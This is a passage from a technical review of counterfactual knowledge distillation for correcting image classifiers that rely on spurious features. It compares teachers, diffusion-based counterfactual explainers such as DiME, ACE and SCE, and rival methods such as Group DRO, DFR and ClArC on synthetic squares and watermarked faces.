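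Correcting only the last layer also has a drawback, because the earlier layers still compute the background's brightness and later training on biased data could easily restore its weight. Training from scratch might let the network develop different features, but it would take more computation and carry a greater risk of memorising the new images.

### Human, oracle, mask and random teachers

In the 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues compare four teachers on Squares. The human teacher sees the original image and its counterfactual side by side and clicks to discard the counterfactual or add it to the training data. This teacher needs to know the subject but not machine learning.

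The oracle teacher is a second network that learned the same task from data without the spurious correlation. If $f_S$ is the student and $f_O$ the oracle, CFKD discards a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ when

$$f_O(\tilde{x})=f_S(\tilde{x})$$

and adds it with its original label otherwise. The student always assigns $\tilde{x}$ to the target class, so the two agree exactly when the oracle also thinks that the class has changed.

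The mask-based teacher doesn't classify anything. It has a mask $M$ for each image, with the value 1 on pixels that show the causal feature and −1 on all others, and it computes

$$T=\sum_p M_p\,|x_p-\tilde{x}_p|,$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. A positive $T$ means that most of the change took place in the causal region, and the teacher then treats the counterfactual as true.

This rule can go wrong when the causal feature is small. Suppose the square occupied 8 by 8 pixels, leaving 4,032 pixels for the background. An explainer that brightened the square by 0.6 would contribute $64\times 0.6=38.4$ to the sum, but a change of only 0.01 across the background would subtract 40.3. The teacher would label this counterfactual false even though a dark square had become a bright one, and CFKD would add it with that wrong label.

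The random teacher is a control and decides by the equivalent of a coin toss.

The team ran one round of CFKD with each teacher at a correlation parameter of 0.6. If the parameter is the ordinary correlation coefficient, as the 98:2 split for 0.96 suggests, one image in five broke the usual pairing of square and background. The human, oracle and mask-based teachers all improved the student, the oracle most, while the random teacher reduced it to chance performance. Bender and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from more images.

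The collapse is more severe than the 2025 pseudocode would suggest. Under that pseudocode, random judgements do harm only when a true counterfactual enters the training data with its old label. If all the counterfactuals were false, a teacher that called a random half of them false would add that half with correct labels, and the student should improve. In the 2023 algorithm, a random teacher would mislabel half of all the counterfactuals on average, whatever they showed. The experiment may have used that version, or many of the counterfactuals may have been true. The second explanation is plausible at the milder correlation, where the student had more reason to use the square.

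In either case, the random teacher is a poor test of adding images without knowledge, because it also adds wrong labels. A fairer comparison is Bender and colleagues' untargeted augmentation with a diffusion model, which had not helped on the follicles. On Squares, at a correlation of 0.96, it raised the AGA only from 51.1% to 54.9%. This supports their conclusion that extra images alone explain little of CFKD's gain, but it doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from the explainer's.

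The comparison of teachers did not include one that called every counterfactual false. Such a teacher would take no effort and would help separate the teacher's contribution from the explainer's. At a correlation of 0.96 the student barely uses the square, so this teacher might be right most of the time in the first round. If it did nearly as well as the oracle, the explainer would deserve most of the credit on Squares. In later rounds, once the explainer began to change the square, this teacher would fail because it would label bright squares as dark.

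### What the oracle knows

The most obvious objection to the Squares results is that the oracle has information no user has. It learned from balanced data, and anyone with that data could train the classifier on it directly, without counterfactuals.

Bender and colleagues made this point in 2023, calling the oracle unsuitable for real applications. They defend it as a stand-in for a human expert that lets researchers run large experiments and others repeat them. Delzer and Bender state the underlying assumption that a practitioner knows the subject well enough to classify images accurately, including those from minority groups.

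I think that's a reasonable assumption for Squares.

A person who knows that the square's brightness defines the class can judge a dark square on a dark background without having seen a balanced dataset. The human teacher's success in the 2025 experiment supports this, as does a 2023 experiment on faces with a brightness shift, in which a human and an oracle gave similar results.

An oracle may still be better than a person at borderline cases. A network can learn that the classes divide at exactly 0.5, while few people could reliably tell a square of 0.48 from one of 0.52. People also tend to see the same patch as brighter against a dark background than against a bright one, so the confounder could influence the human teacher too. However, Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD tolerates a teacher's mistakes about as well as ordinary training tolerates mistakes in human labels. The random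 teacher tests only the case where the judgements contain no information.

Bender and colleagues also report that CFKD remained effective when the correlation parameter was 0 and there was no constructed shortcut to remove. They infer that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown confounders. It may also have passed on general knowledge of the task, since the oracle learned from an extended dataset. A real expert would have such knowledge too, so this is not an argument against using CFKD. But it means some of the improvement on biased data may have little to do with the confounder.

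### What an expert would have to do

If an expert can replace the oracle in principle, the remaining question is how much work that would be. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of the 800 training and 200 validation images, and the oracle judged all of them:

$$4\times(800+200)=4{,}000.$$

At five seconds per judgement, an expert would need about five and a half hours for one round on Squares. At 30 seconds, which might be more realistic for tissue images, the round would take more than 33 hours. The competing methods would need only one group label for each of the 1,000 images, but the person labelling them would have to know the confounder, whereas the teacher in CFKD only has to know the classes.

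Delzer and Bender chose the best student by using feedback accuracy to decide how many passes of training to keep, up to 20. They don't say whether they generated new counterfactuals for each candidate. If they did, even one per validation image would require up to 4,000 more judgements.

The 2023 experiments of Bender and colleagues indicate how many judgements people can make. For the follicles, they made 300 judgements themselves. For photographs of faces, they used 500 counterfactuals per round for up to five rounds, or up to 12 when the correlation was perfect. This required up to 2,500 or 6,000 judgements, which an oracle made in the main experiments. The 2025 paper acknowledges that human feedback becomes impractical when thousands of images need it.

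An expert can save labour by judging many counterfactuals at once. In 2023, Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that applies SpRAy to counterfactuals instead of heatmaps. It groups the counterfactuals by the kind of change the explainer made and plots them as points on a plane. The expert then draws boxes around the groups in which the wrong feature changed. On Squares, all the background flips might form one group, and a few boxes could replace thousands of clicks. In the experiment on faces with a brightness shift, this teacher did about as well as the human and the oracle. But it depends on clean clusters, and Bender and colleagues expect it to be less precise when a student uses many different wrong strategies.

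The expert could also judge fewer images. If only a quarter of the 800 training images yielded one background flip each, 200 judgements would raise each minority group from 8 images to 106 and lower the correlation from 0.96 to 0.58. The groups would still be far from balanced, but the expert would do a twentieth of the work. The published experiments on Squares vary the size of the dataset and the strength of the correlation, but not the share of images the teacher judges.

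## Generating the images: four explainers compared

To correct a student on Squares, CFKD needs images in which the background has changed but the square has not. Whether it gets them depends on the explainer. In their 2025 paper on CFKD, Bender and colleagues replaced their own explainer, SCE, with three others, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. With two of the three, the student's accuracy on Squares didn't improve.

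All four explainers follow the gradient of a network's output, which shows how strongly and in which direction each pixel affects that output. ACE, DiME and FastDiME use the gradient of the student itself, while SCE uses that of a smoother imitation of the student. The explainers differ mainly in how they prevent the gradient from producing noise.

### Why following the gradient produces noise

The simplest way to search for a counterfactual is to change the pixels directly. If $f_{y'}(x)$ is the student's confidence that image $x$ belongs to the target class $y'$, each step adds a small multiple $\eta$ of the gradient:

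$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,\nabla_x f_{y'}(x_k).$$

The search stops when the student assigns the image to $y'$. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the search can end in an adversarial example.

This happens because an image has so many pixels. A 64-by-64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. Suppose a student computes its score as a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts the score by

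$$12{,}288\times 0.02\times 0.01\approx 2.46.$$

That is enough to raise the student's confidence in the target class from 20% to about 74%, although no pixel has changed by more than three of the usual 255 brightness levels. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only 0.02. The gradient gives the pattern of tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction, which looks like noise to a person.

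Adversarial examples are nearly useless to CFKD. An adversarial example shows the same dark square on the same bright background as the original image, so the teacher correctly judges the counterfactual false. CFKD then adds this near-copy, with the original label, to the original image's group. If every training image yielded one such copy, all four groups would double in size and the correlation between square and background would stay at 0.96.

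### Searching with a normalizing flow

The 2023 version of CFKD avoided this problem with Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, a method by Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues. It uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $g(z)$ and can also convert any image back into its code. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+\eta\,\nabla_z f_{y'}\big(g(z_k)\big),\qquad x_{k+1}=g(z_{k+1}).$$

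The chain rule shows what this does to the image. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. For a small step, the image changes by approximately

$$\delta x\approx \eta\,JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_x f_{y'}(x).$$

The factor $JJ^{\top}$ is the only difference from the pixel search. It strengthens changes that the flow makes easily and weakens the others. For example, a unit change in the code might shift the background's brightness by 1 but add only 0.01 of some noise pattern. $JJ^{\top}$ would then multiply the background part of the gradient by 1 and the noise part by 0.0001. Bender and colleagues summarise the proof as showing that the search moves almost along the data manifold.

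But the search can still exploit the student's small local errors among realistic images. Bender and colleagues point out in the SCE paper that Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals, ACE, DiME and FastDiME have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Diffusion models

The four explainers in the comparison use a diffusion model instead of a flow. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a clean image $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

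$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. To edit a picture, an explainer can add a moderate amount of noise and let the network remove it again. The noise covers faint pixel patterns but leaves large shapes recognisable, and the network fills in the details with ones that resemble its training images.

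A program can also steer the denoising. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the network proposes for the next, slightly cleaner image, guided diffusion shifts the mean against the gradient of a loss $L$:

$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu-\Sigma\,\nabla L,\ \Sigma\big).$$

If the loss is low when the student recognises the target class, this produces images of that class. However, the loss has to be computed on a noisy image, where an ordinary classifier's gradient is unreliable because the classifier has learned only from clean images.

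### DiME

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) solved this in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* with DiME, a method that gives the classifier a clean image at every step.

1. It adds noise to the original image up to level 60, in a diffusion process of 200 steps.
2. It runs the ordinary denoising process from the current noisy image all the way to a clean one.
3. It computes a loss on the clean image. One part measures how far the classifier is from the target class, and the other measures how different the image looks from the original.
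4. It uses the gradient of this loss to steer the noisy image one level down.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. If the classifier still doesn't assign the result to the target class, DiME starts again with more weight on the classification loss. It gives up after three attempts.

Producing the clean image in step 2 from the noisy one takes as many as 59 passes through the network, and calculating the exact gradient through all of them would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead approximate the gradient by treating the noise as fixed. By the mixing formula above, the clean image then changes by $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ for each unit of change in the noisy one, so DiME divides the gradient on the clean image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and applies it to the noisy image.

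This shortcut is a likely weak point because the classifier's raw pixel gradient does not pass back through the diffusion model and so keeps all its adversarial detail. Only the remaining denoising steps can remove that detail, and there are few of them near the end. The clean image is also a new random sample each time, which can make the gradients noisy, as Weng, Pegios and colleagues note in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023). Jeanneret and colleagues had argued in 2022 that the effects of this randomness partly average out over the steps, and that it has the benefit of making the counterfactuals more varied.

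DiME is also slow. The 60 steered steps and the inner denoising runs of 59, 58, 57 steps and so on add up to

$$60+\frac{59\times 60}{2}=1{,}830$$

denoising steps per attempt. This agrees with the figure of around 1,800 in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026).

### FastDiME

Weng and colleagues removed the inner runs. Their method, FastDiME, takes the network's estimate $\bar\varepsilon$ of the noise in the current image and calculates a clean image from it in one step:

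$$\bar{x}_t=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\bar\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

The number of network passes grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ instead of $T^2$, and Weng and colleagues report a 20-fold speedup. The one-step estimate is the average of all the clean images that could lie under the noise. Averaging makes the gradient steadier, but when there is a lot of noise the average is a blurry face, and the classifier may respond differently to a blurry face than to a sharp one.

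FastDiME also limits where the image can change. After a warm-up period, it compares the clean estimate with the original at each step and marks the pixels that differ by more than a threshold. Everywhere else, it restores the original, with the appropriate amount of noise. This suits its purpose, because Weng and colleagues designed it to add or remove a known shortcut, such as a cardiac pacemaker in a chest X-ray, and then measure how much a diagnostic classifier's confidence changed. A shortcut that changes the whole image faintly may fall below the threshold and disappear again. *MaskDiME* (2026) extends the idea with masks that follow the classifier's gradients.

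### ACE

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie followed DiME with ACE in 2023. ACE passes the gradient back through the diffusion model, as Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals does with a flow. At each step it adds a fixed amount of noise to the current image, removes it with the diffusion model, and shows the result to the classifier. With $D$ for the whole process of adding and removing noise, the gradient with respect to the current image is

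$$\nabla_x f_{y'}\big(D(x)\big)=J_D^{\top}\,\nabla f_{y'},$$

where $J_D$ describes how the denoised image responds to changes in the current one. A faint pixel pattern that the denoising would erase has little effect on the denoised image, so $J_D^{\top}$ suppresses it. ACE also penalises differences from the original. At the end, a procedure called RePaint restores the original pixels in regions that need not change, and the diffusion model blends them with the rest.

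Weng and colleagues observe that the classifier does not guide ACE's final repainting, so the image may return to its original class. ACE also typically runs for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the classifier's prediction has changed. According to Bender and colleagues, many of its successful counterfactuals are hard to distinguish from the originals, so some adversarial changes evidently remain.

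### SCE

Bender and colleagues built the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) on ACE. They argue that a counterfactual should be easy to understand as well as realistic and close to the original. For a face on the border between smiling and serious, the smallest change might be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, while a clear change to the mouth would be larger but easier to understand. They also consider showing the student's strategy more important than image quality.

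SCE is therefore designed to meet three requirements that William Swartout and Johanna Moore proposed in 1993 for explaining expert systems, with a separate mechanism for each. Fidelity means that a counterfactual reflects what the classifier generally responds to. Understandability means that it changes only a few features. Sufficiency means that the counterfactuals of an image together reveal all the features that matter.

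**Smoothing for fidelity.** SCE does not follow the student's own gradient. It first trains a second network, the surrogate $\hat f$, to reproduce the student's outputs with fewer irregularities. Suppose the student's score for "dark square" depends on the background's brightness $b$ as follows:

$$s(b)=(b-0.5)+0.05\sin(100\,b).$$

Overall, the score rises with $b$, and the answer changes near $b=0.5$. But the slope is $1+5\cos(100b)$, which varies between −4 and 6. A search that starts at $b=0.8$ and moves downhill gets stuck in the next dip, at most 0.063 away, where the background is still bright. Averaging the slope over a window of that width removes the ripple and leaves a slope of 1, so the search reaches the boundary.

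Averaging the gradient with a smoothing function $k$ gives the gradient of a smoothed classifier, $(\nabla f)*k=\nabla(f*k)$. Computing this average directly would require evaluating the student at very many neighbouring images, so SCE uses the surrogate instead. The surrogate trains on adversarially altered images and on blends of two images, with softened target values, and has smoother activation functions than usual.

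Let $f$ now be the student's score for the original class, which is negative when the student prefers the other class. SCE starts at $z=x$ and repeats the step

$$z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\nabla\big(\hat f\circ D\big)(z),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $D$ again adds and removes noise. The surrogate only guides the search. SCE checks the student itself after each step and stops once $f(z)$ falls below a chosen threshold, so every counterfactual it returns does change the student's answer. A surrogate that relied on different features from the student could still lead the search in the wrong direction.

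**Limiting each counterfactual to one change.** SCE adds a penalty proportional to the total pixel change, $\lVert z-x\rVert_1$, and uses RePaint to restore the original pixels outside the region that matters. Both ideas come from earlier explainers, but ACE repaints only at the end, while SCE repaints after every step. If repainting returns the image to its original class, SCE detects this at the next check and continues the search.

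**Blocking directions already used.** ACE, DiME and FastDiME can make a second counterfactual of an image only by running again with different random noise, which may well produce the same change. SCE prevents this repetition by locking directions it has already used, both in the latent representation and among the pixels. In an example from Bender and colleagues, SCE made two counterfactuals of a face that counted as not smiling. One covered the smile with heavy makeup, and the other outlined the face in black and left the mouth alone. Finally, SCE groups similar changes from the whole dataset and ranks the groups by the size of their average change, largest first.

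Bender and Morik (2026) explain in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* that SCE struggles to make more than two counterfactuals per image because its lock masks the parts it has already changed. The lock also restricts SCE to changes that don't overlap. This could matter for follicles, where size and the layers of granulosa cells occupy the same part of the image. If the first counterfactual enlarged a follicle, the lock might prevent the second from adding a layer of cells.

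### Which parts of SCE matter

Bender and colleagues removed each part of SCE in turn and used the resulting counterfactuals to correct a student on Squares. They measured the gain, which is the share of the student's errors that the correction eliminated:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{100\%-\text{accuracy before}}.$$

The complete SCE achieved a gain of 93.4%. Without the smoothed surrogate, SCE changed the student's answer for only 2% of the images, and the gain was zero. The gain was 32.8% without the diffusion model, 68.7% without the limit to one change, and 89.9% without the lock.

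The lock probably has little effect on Squares because the student relies almost entirely on one confounder, which leaves little for a second kind of counterfactual to add. Blocking used directions should matter more when a student relies on several confounders, but the results on Squares can't confirm this.

Removing the limit to one change made background changes much rarer. This is unexpected, because the background covers most of the image and changing it takes a large edit, which the limit might be expected to discourage. Bender and colleagues measured how often the background was the dominant change, as a percentage of how often it should have been. This fell from 103.9% to 25.8% without the limit. The diversity of the counterfactuals also fell, from 95.5 to 6.5, possibly because a first counterfactual that alters the square and the background together leaves nothing for a second one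 to change. A diversity of 0 means that both counterfactuals of an image change the same features in the same proportions.

### Swapping the explainer

In the swap experiment, Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with each of the four explainers on three datasets, each with 1,000 images and a correlation parameter of 0.96. Smiling contains photographs of faces with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person is smiling. Camelyon17 contains tissue patches with or without tumour cells, and the confounder is the hospital they come from. The table gives the student's average group accuracy (AGA) in per cent.

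| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE improved the student on all three datasets, but on Smiling ACE was a negligible 0.2 points behind. On these figures, a user who already suspected a small watermark would have little reason to prefer SCE to ACE.

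Bender and colleagues attribute the failures to three problems: a bias towards features that cover few pixels, searches that don't converge, and a lack of diversity. They don't say which problem caused which result, but their measurements in the SCE paper help to separate them. They recorded how often each explainer changed the student's answer, and how many of these counterfactuals also changed the answer of a second network, trained from a different random start to imitate the student. An adversarial change exploits the particular weights of one network, so it usually fails on the other. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that produced a usable counterfactual.

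| Explainer | Squares | Smiling | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 9.1% | 11.0% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 8.8% | 8.5% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 96.1% | 94.0% | 53.0% |

**ACE on Squares.** ACE changed the student's answer for only 3.4% of the images, or about 27 of the 800 training images if the rate was the same in the swap experiment, which is too few to balance the groups. The main problem seems to have been convergence, with the student's gradient too irregular to lead ACE from a bright background to a dark one. SCE succeeded with its smoothed surrogate, but changed the answer for only 2% of the images without it. ACE's penalties also favour small features, since they penalise changing the background far more than changing the square, but SCE succeeded despite a similar penalty.

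On Smiling, the confounder is a watermark in one corner of the picture, so favouring small, local changes leads ACE towards it. Even so, only 19.0% of ACE's counterfactuals were usable, compared with 94.0% for SCE. The students corrected with each method were still almost equally accurate, so generating more usable counterfactuals may not help much once there are enough.

On Smiling, DiME changed the student's answer for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of these counterfactuals also worked on the second network. Most were therefore adversarial, which is expected because DiME doesn't pass the gradient back through the diffusion model. On Squares, the background was never the main change in its counterfactuals.

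On Camelyon17, DiME and FastDiME both left the student less accurate than before, at about the level of guessing. Wrong labels could cause this drop, whereas near-copies of the original images would not obviously do so. If an explainer altered the tissue so much that the correct class changed, and the oracle teacher did not detect this, CFKD would add the image with its old label. Bender and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

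The test with a second network may be biased toward SCE, because SCE finds its counterfactuals with a network that imitates the student and the test uses another such network. AGA does not have this problem because it measures the corrected student directly.

### How stable the ranking is

The Berlin group has published gains for the same four explainers in three papers. The table below shows the AGA values from the swap experiment, converted into gains in per cent, next to the SCE paper's results and those of Bender and Morik for Squares.

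| Explainer | Squares, swap | Squares, SCE paper | Squares, Bender and Morik | Smiling, swap | Smiling, SCE paper | Camelyon17, swap | Camelyon17, SCE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 37.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| DiME | 0.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 | −15.4 | −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 75.7 | −3.3 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 8.3 | −10.1 | 16.3 |
| SCE | 88.8 | 93.4 | 88.8 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 52.3 | 22.0 |

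SCE has the highest gain in every column, and ACE never helped on Squares. The other results vary widely between papers. FastDiME eliminated three quarters of the errors on Squares in the swap experiment but almost none in the other two papers. This casts doubt on its AGA of 88.1%, which would otherwise be the best evidence that CFKD can work well on Squares with a different explainer. ACE nearly matched SCE on Smiling, but in only one of the two papers.

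Some of the variation may come from differences in set-up. The SCE paper describes a version of Camelyon17 in which all the tumour patches come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, which is a stronger correlation than 0.96. Chance could also explain part of the variation, because the papers report single values without a measure of spread between runs.

The comparison also calls for caution because the 2025 CFKD paper shares four of its six authors, including its first author, with the SCE paper. The group knows its own explainer best, and it ran the others on datasets they weren't designed for. DiME's settings, for instance, come from experiments on photographs of faces. The comparison was not necessarily unfair, since the group's version of ACE clearly works on the kind of task for which Jeanneret and colleagues developed it. On faces without a watermark, ACE changed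 the student's answer for 99% of the images, against 81% for SCE, and more of its counterfactuals passed the test with the second network. But a test would be more convincing if each explainer's developers chose its settings.

### Computing cost

All of these explainers need a trained diffusion model, and SCE also has to train its surrogate before it can make the first counterfactual. According to Bender and colleagues, SCE then needs up to $K\times T$ forward and backward passes through the diffusion model for each image, where $K$ is the number of counterfactuals and $T$ is the number of search steps per counterfactual. Repainting adds up to $K\times T$ more forward passes. SCE should need fewer steps than ACE, because the smoothed gradient leads it more directly to the boundary and the search stops there.

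Bender and Morik measured the speed on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. They used the largest batch of images that would fit and timed only the generation.

| Explainer | Squares, counterfactuals per second | Faces, counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ACE | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FastDiME | 2.95 | 1.25 |

At 0.02 per second, one counterfactual takes 50 seconds. The 4,000 that Delzer and Bender generated for one round on Squares would take

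$$\frac{4{,}000}{0.02}=200{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 56\ \text{hours}.$$

The speed is rounded to two decimal places, so the true figure could be from 44 to 74 hours. Even the lower figure exceeds the roughly 33 hours an expert would need to judge the images at 30 seconds each. FastDiME would need only 23 minutes, but this speed is of little use if most of its counterfactuals are adversarial.

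Several processors can generate counterfactuals in parallel, since each image's counterfactuals are independent of the others. Bender and Morik instead avoid the step-by-step search with a diffusion autoencoder, which edits a compact description of the image and then decodes the result. It made about 64 counterfactuals per second on Squares, roughly 3,200 times as many as SCE. Its better version had a gain of 82.6%, compared with 88.8% for SCE.

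## Smiling faces with a watermark: few contradicting images and rival corrections

Most other methods for correcting a Clever Hans strategy generate no images. They rely on real images that contradict the strategy, so the number of these images matters. Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four such methods on photographs of faces in which a watermark is correlated with smiling. Only eight training images in each minority group contradicted this correlation.

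### The watermarked faces

The photographs come from CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "smiling". Delzer and Bender shrank the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and pasted a watermark into the lower right corner of each. The watermark's opacity varies continuously from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), and they count it as bold above 0.5.

In the symmetric version of the dataset, the watermark is bold on 98% of the smiling faces and 2% of the unsmiling ones. The 800 training images include eight smiling faces with a faint watermark and eight unsmiling faces with a bold one. The 200 validation images include two of each. In the asymmetric version, the watermark is bold on half of the unsmiling faces but only 2% of the smiling ones. A bold watermark is therefore evidence that the person is not smiling, and smiling faces with a bold watermark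 are the only minority group.

The test set contains 4,850 images from each group, so the 95% confidence interval for a group's accuracy is at most 1.4 points either way. These results are therefore much more precise than those for the follicles.

On the symmetric version, the uncorrected student was right on 94.0% of the validation images but only 51.3% of the test images. It had not memorised the exceptions either. Its accuracy on the training images was 89.8% overall, with an average group accuracy (AGA) of 55.0%. If $M$ is its mean accuracy on the two majority groups and $m$ its mean accuracy on the two minority groups, then

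$$0.98M+0.02m=89.8,\qquad \frac{M+m}{2}=55.0,$$

which gives $M=91.25$ and $m=18.75$. The student had therefore learned only 3 of the 16 exceptions. On the asymmetric version, it classified all 800 training images correctly, exceptions included, and still had an AGA of only 59.4% on the test images.

### Group DRO: training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so 16 exceptions among 800 have little influence. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimise the loss of whichever group does worst. Their method is called Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, Group DRO solves

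$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

A rule that uses only the watermark has a low average loss but a very high loss on unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, so this objective penalises the rule heavily. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and increases the weight of any group whose loss has been high. The algorithm needs a group label for every training image.

This objective fails if the network memorises the exceptions, because even the highest group loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues showed this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With ordinary settings, Group DRO classified all the training images correctly, but its worst group accuracy (WGA) on test images was 76.9%. They then made weight decay, a penalty on large weights, 10,000 times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. WGA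 rose to 84.6% with Group DRO, while ordinary training under the same penalty reached only 21.3%.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen by the user. For groups of 8 and 392 images, the added terms are $0.354C$ and $0.051C$, so training gives more weight to the small group.

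However, the smallest group in their own three datasets had 56 images, seven times as many as the eight here. Each majority group of the watermarked faces is 49 times as large as each minority group, so giving every exception a weight of 49 would balance them. But this adds no variety, because it amounts to showing the network the same eight faces from each minority group 49 times.

Eight faces are also likely to share some features by chance. Suppose a network computed 512 independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of all faces. The chance that all eight faces agree on a given feature is $2\times(1/2)^8=1/128$, so they would agree on four of the 512 on average. The network could use any of these features, instead of the mouth, to recognise the exceptions.

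### DFR: refitting the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the idea that a network may have learned the causal feature even if its predictions don't rely on it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which no image contradicted the usual pairing of bird and background. Its WGA was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but it gave too much weight to the background when one was present.

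DFR therefore keeps all the earlier layers and refits only the last one, on a set $B$ that contains equally many images from each group:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(W h(x_i)+b,\ y_i\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the earlier layers' output for image $x$, $y$ is the correct class, $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the last layer. DFR is fast because this is ordinary logistic regression. It needs group labels only for the images it draws $B$ from.

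The smallest group determines the size of $B$. With eight images per minority group, Delzer and Bender had 32 images for DFR and left the other 768 unused. Each image is by this point a list of 512 numbers, and a linear rule can almost always separate 32 such lists perfectly, whatever their labels, so fitting all 32 is weak evidence that the new last layer uses the mouth.

The earlier layers may also have lost the information that DFR needs. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used a network pretrained on a large photograph collection, whereas Delzer and Bender's students started from random weights and were trained on only 800 faces. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They therefore select features from all layers, and report significantly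 better WGA on several standard benchmarks.

But CFKD refitted the same layer for the watermarked faces and raised AGA by 28 points, so the shortage of images seems to be the bigger problem there, as it does for Squares.

### P-ClArC and RR-ClArC: finding the watermark's direction

The two remaining rivals use the exceptions to find out how the student represents the watermark. After any given layer, the student has turned an image into a list of numbers $a$. Both methods assume that a bolder watermark shifts this list in roughly the same direction $v$ for every image. Researchers can estimate the direction from labels $q$, with $q=1$ for a bold watermark and $q=0$ for a faint one:

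$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)}=\bar a_{q=1}-\bar a_{q=0}.$$

Because $q$ has only two values, $v$ is the difference between the average image with a bold watermark and the average image with a faint one. The calculation uses images from a single class because $v$ would otherwise also include the difference between smiling and unsmiling faces. Among the smiling faces, it compares the average of 392 images with the average of eight. If those eight people are older than the rest, or smile less broadly, $v$ will partly represent age or the smile itself.

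Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which removes this direction from every image. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $z$ for the average representation of images with a faint watermark, it replaces $a$ by

$$a'=a-v\,v^{\top}(a-z).$$

Suppose the representation consisted of two numbers, one for the mouth and one for the watermark, with $a=(0.3,\,0.9)$ and $z=(0.5,\,0.1)$. If $v=(0,1)$ points exactly along the watermark, the result is $(0.3,\,0.1)$, which leaves the mouth unchanged and makes the watermark look faint. If the estimate is tilted to $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, the result is about $(-0.01,\,0.48)$, so the projection removes the information about the mouth and keeps about half of the watermark. Delzer and Bender retrained the layers after the projection, which took at most 25 passes through the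 data.

RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC), which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Hope to Safety*, leaves the representation as it is and trains the student to ignore the direction. It adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The term in brackets is the rate at which the student's output $f$ changes when the representation moves along $v$. The full formula also allows a different weight for each class. If the output changes by 3 per unit, the penalty is $9\lambda$, and if the watermark doesn't affect the output, the penalty is zero. A larger $\lambda$ suppresses the watermark's influence more but lowers accuracy. Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10 million. Dreyer and colleagues note that accuracy on clean images can drop if $v$ overlaps with useful features, as in the tilted example.

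Both methods need labels for the confounder in at least one class. They also need less information from the exceptions than DFR does. They use the eight images only to estimate how the watermark shifts the representation, and this shift should be similar in all of them. DFR has to learn what distinguishes a smile from 32 images.

### SpRAy: group labels from heatmaps

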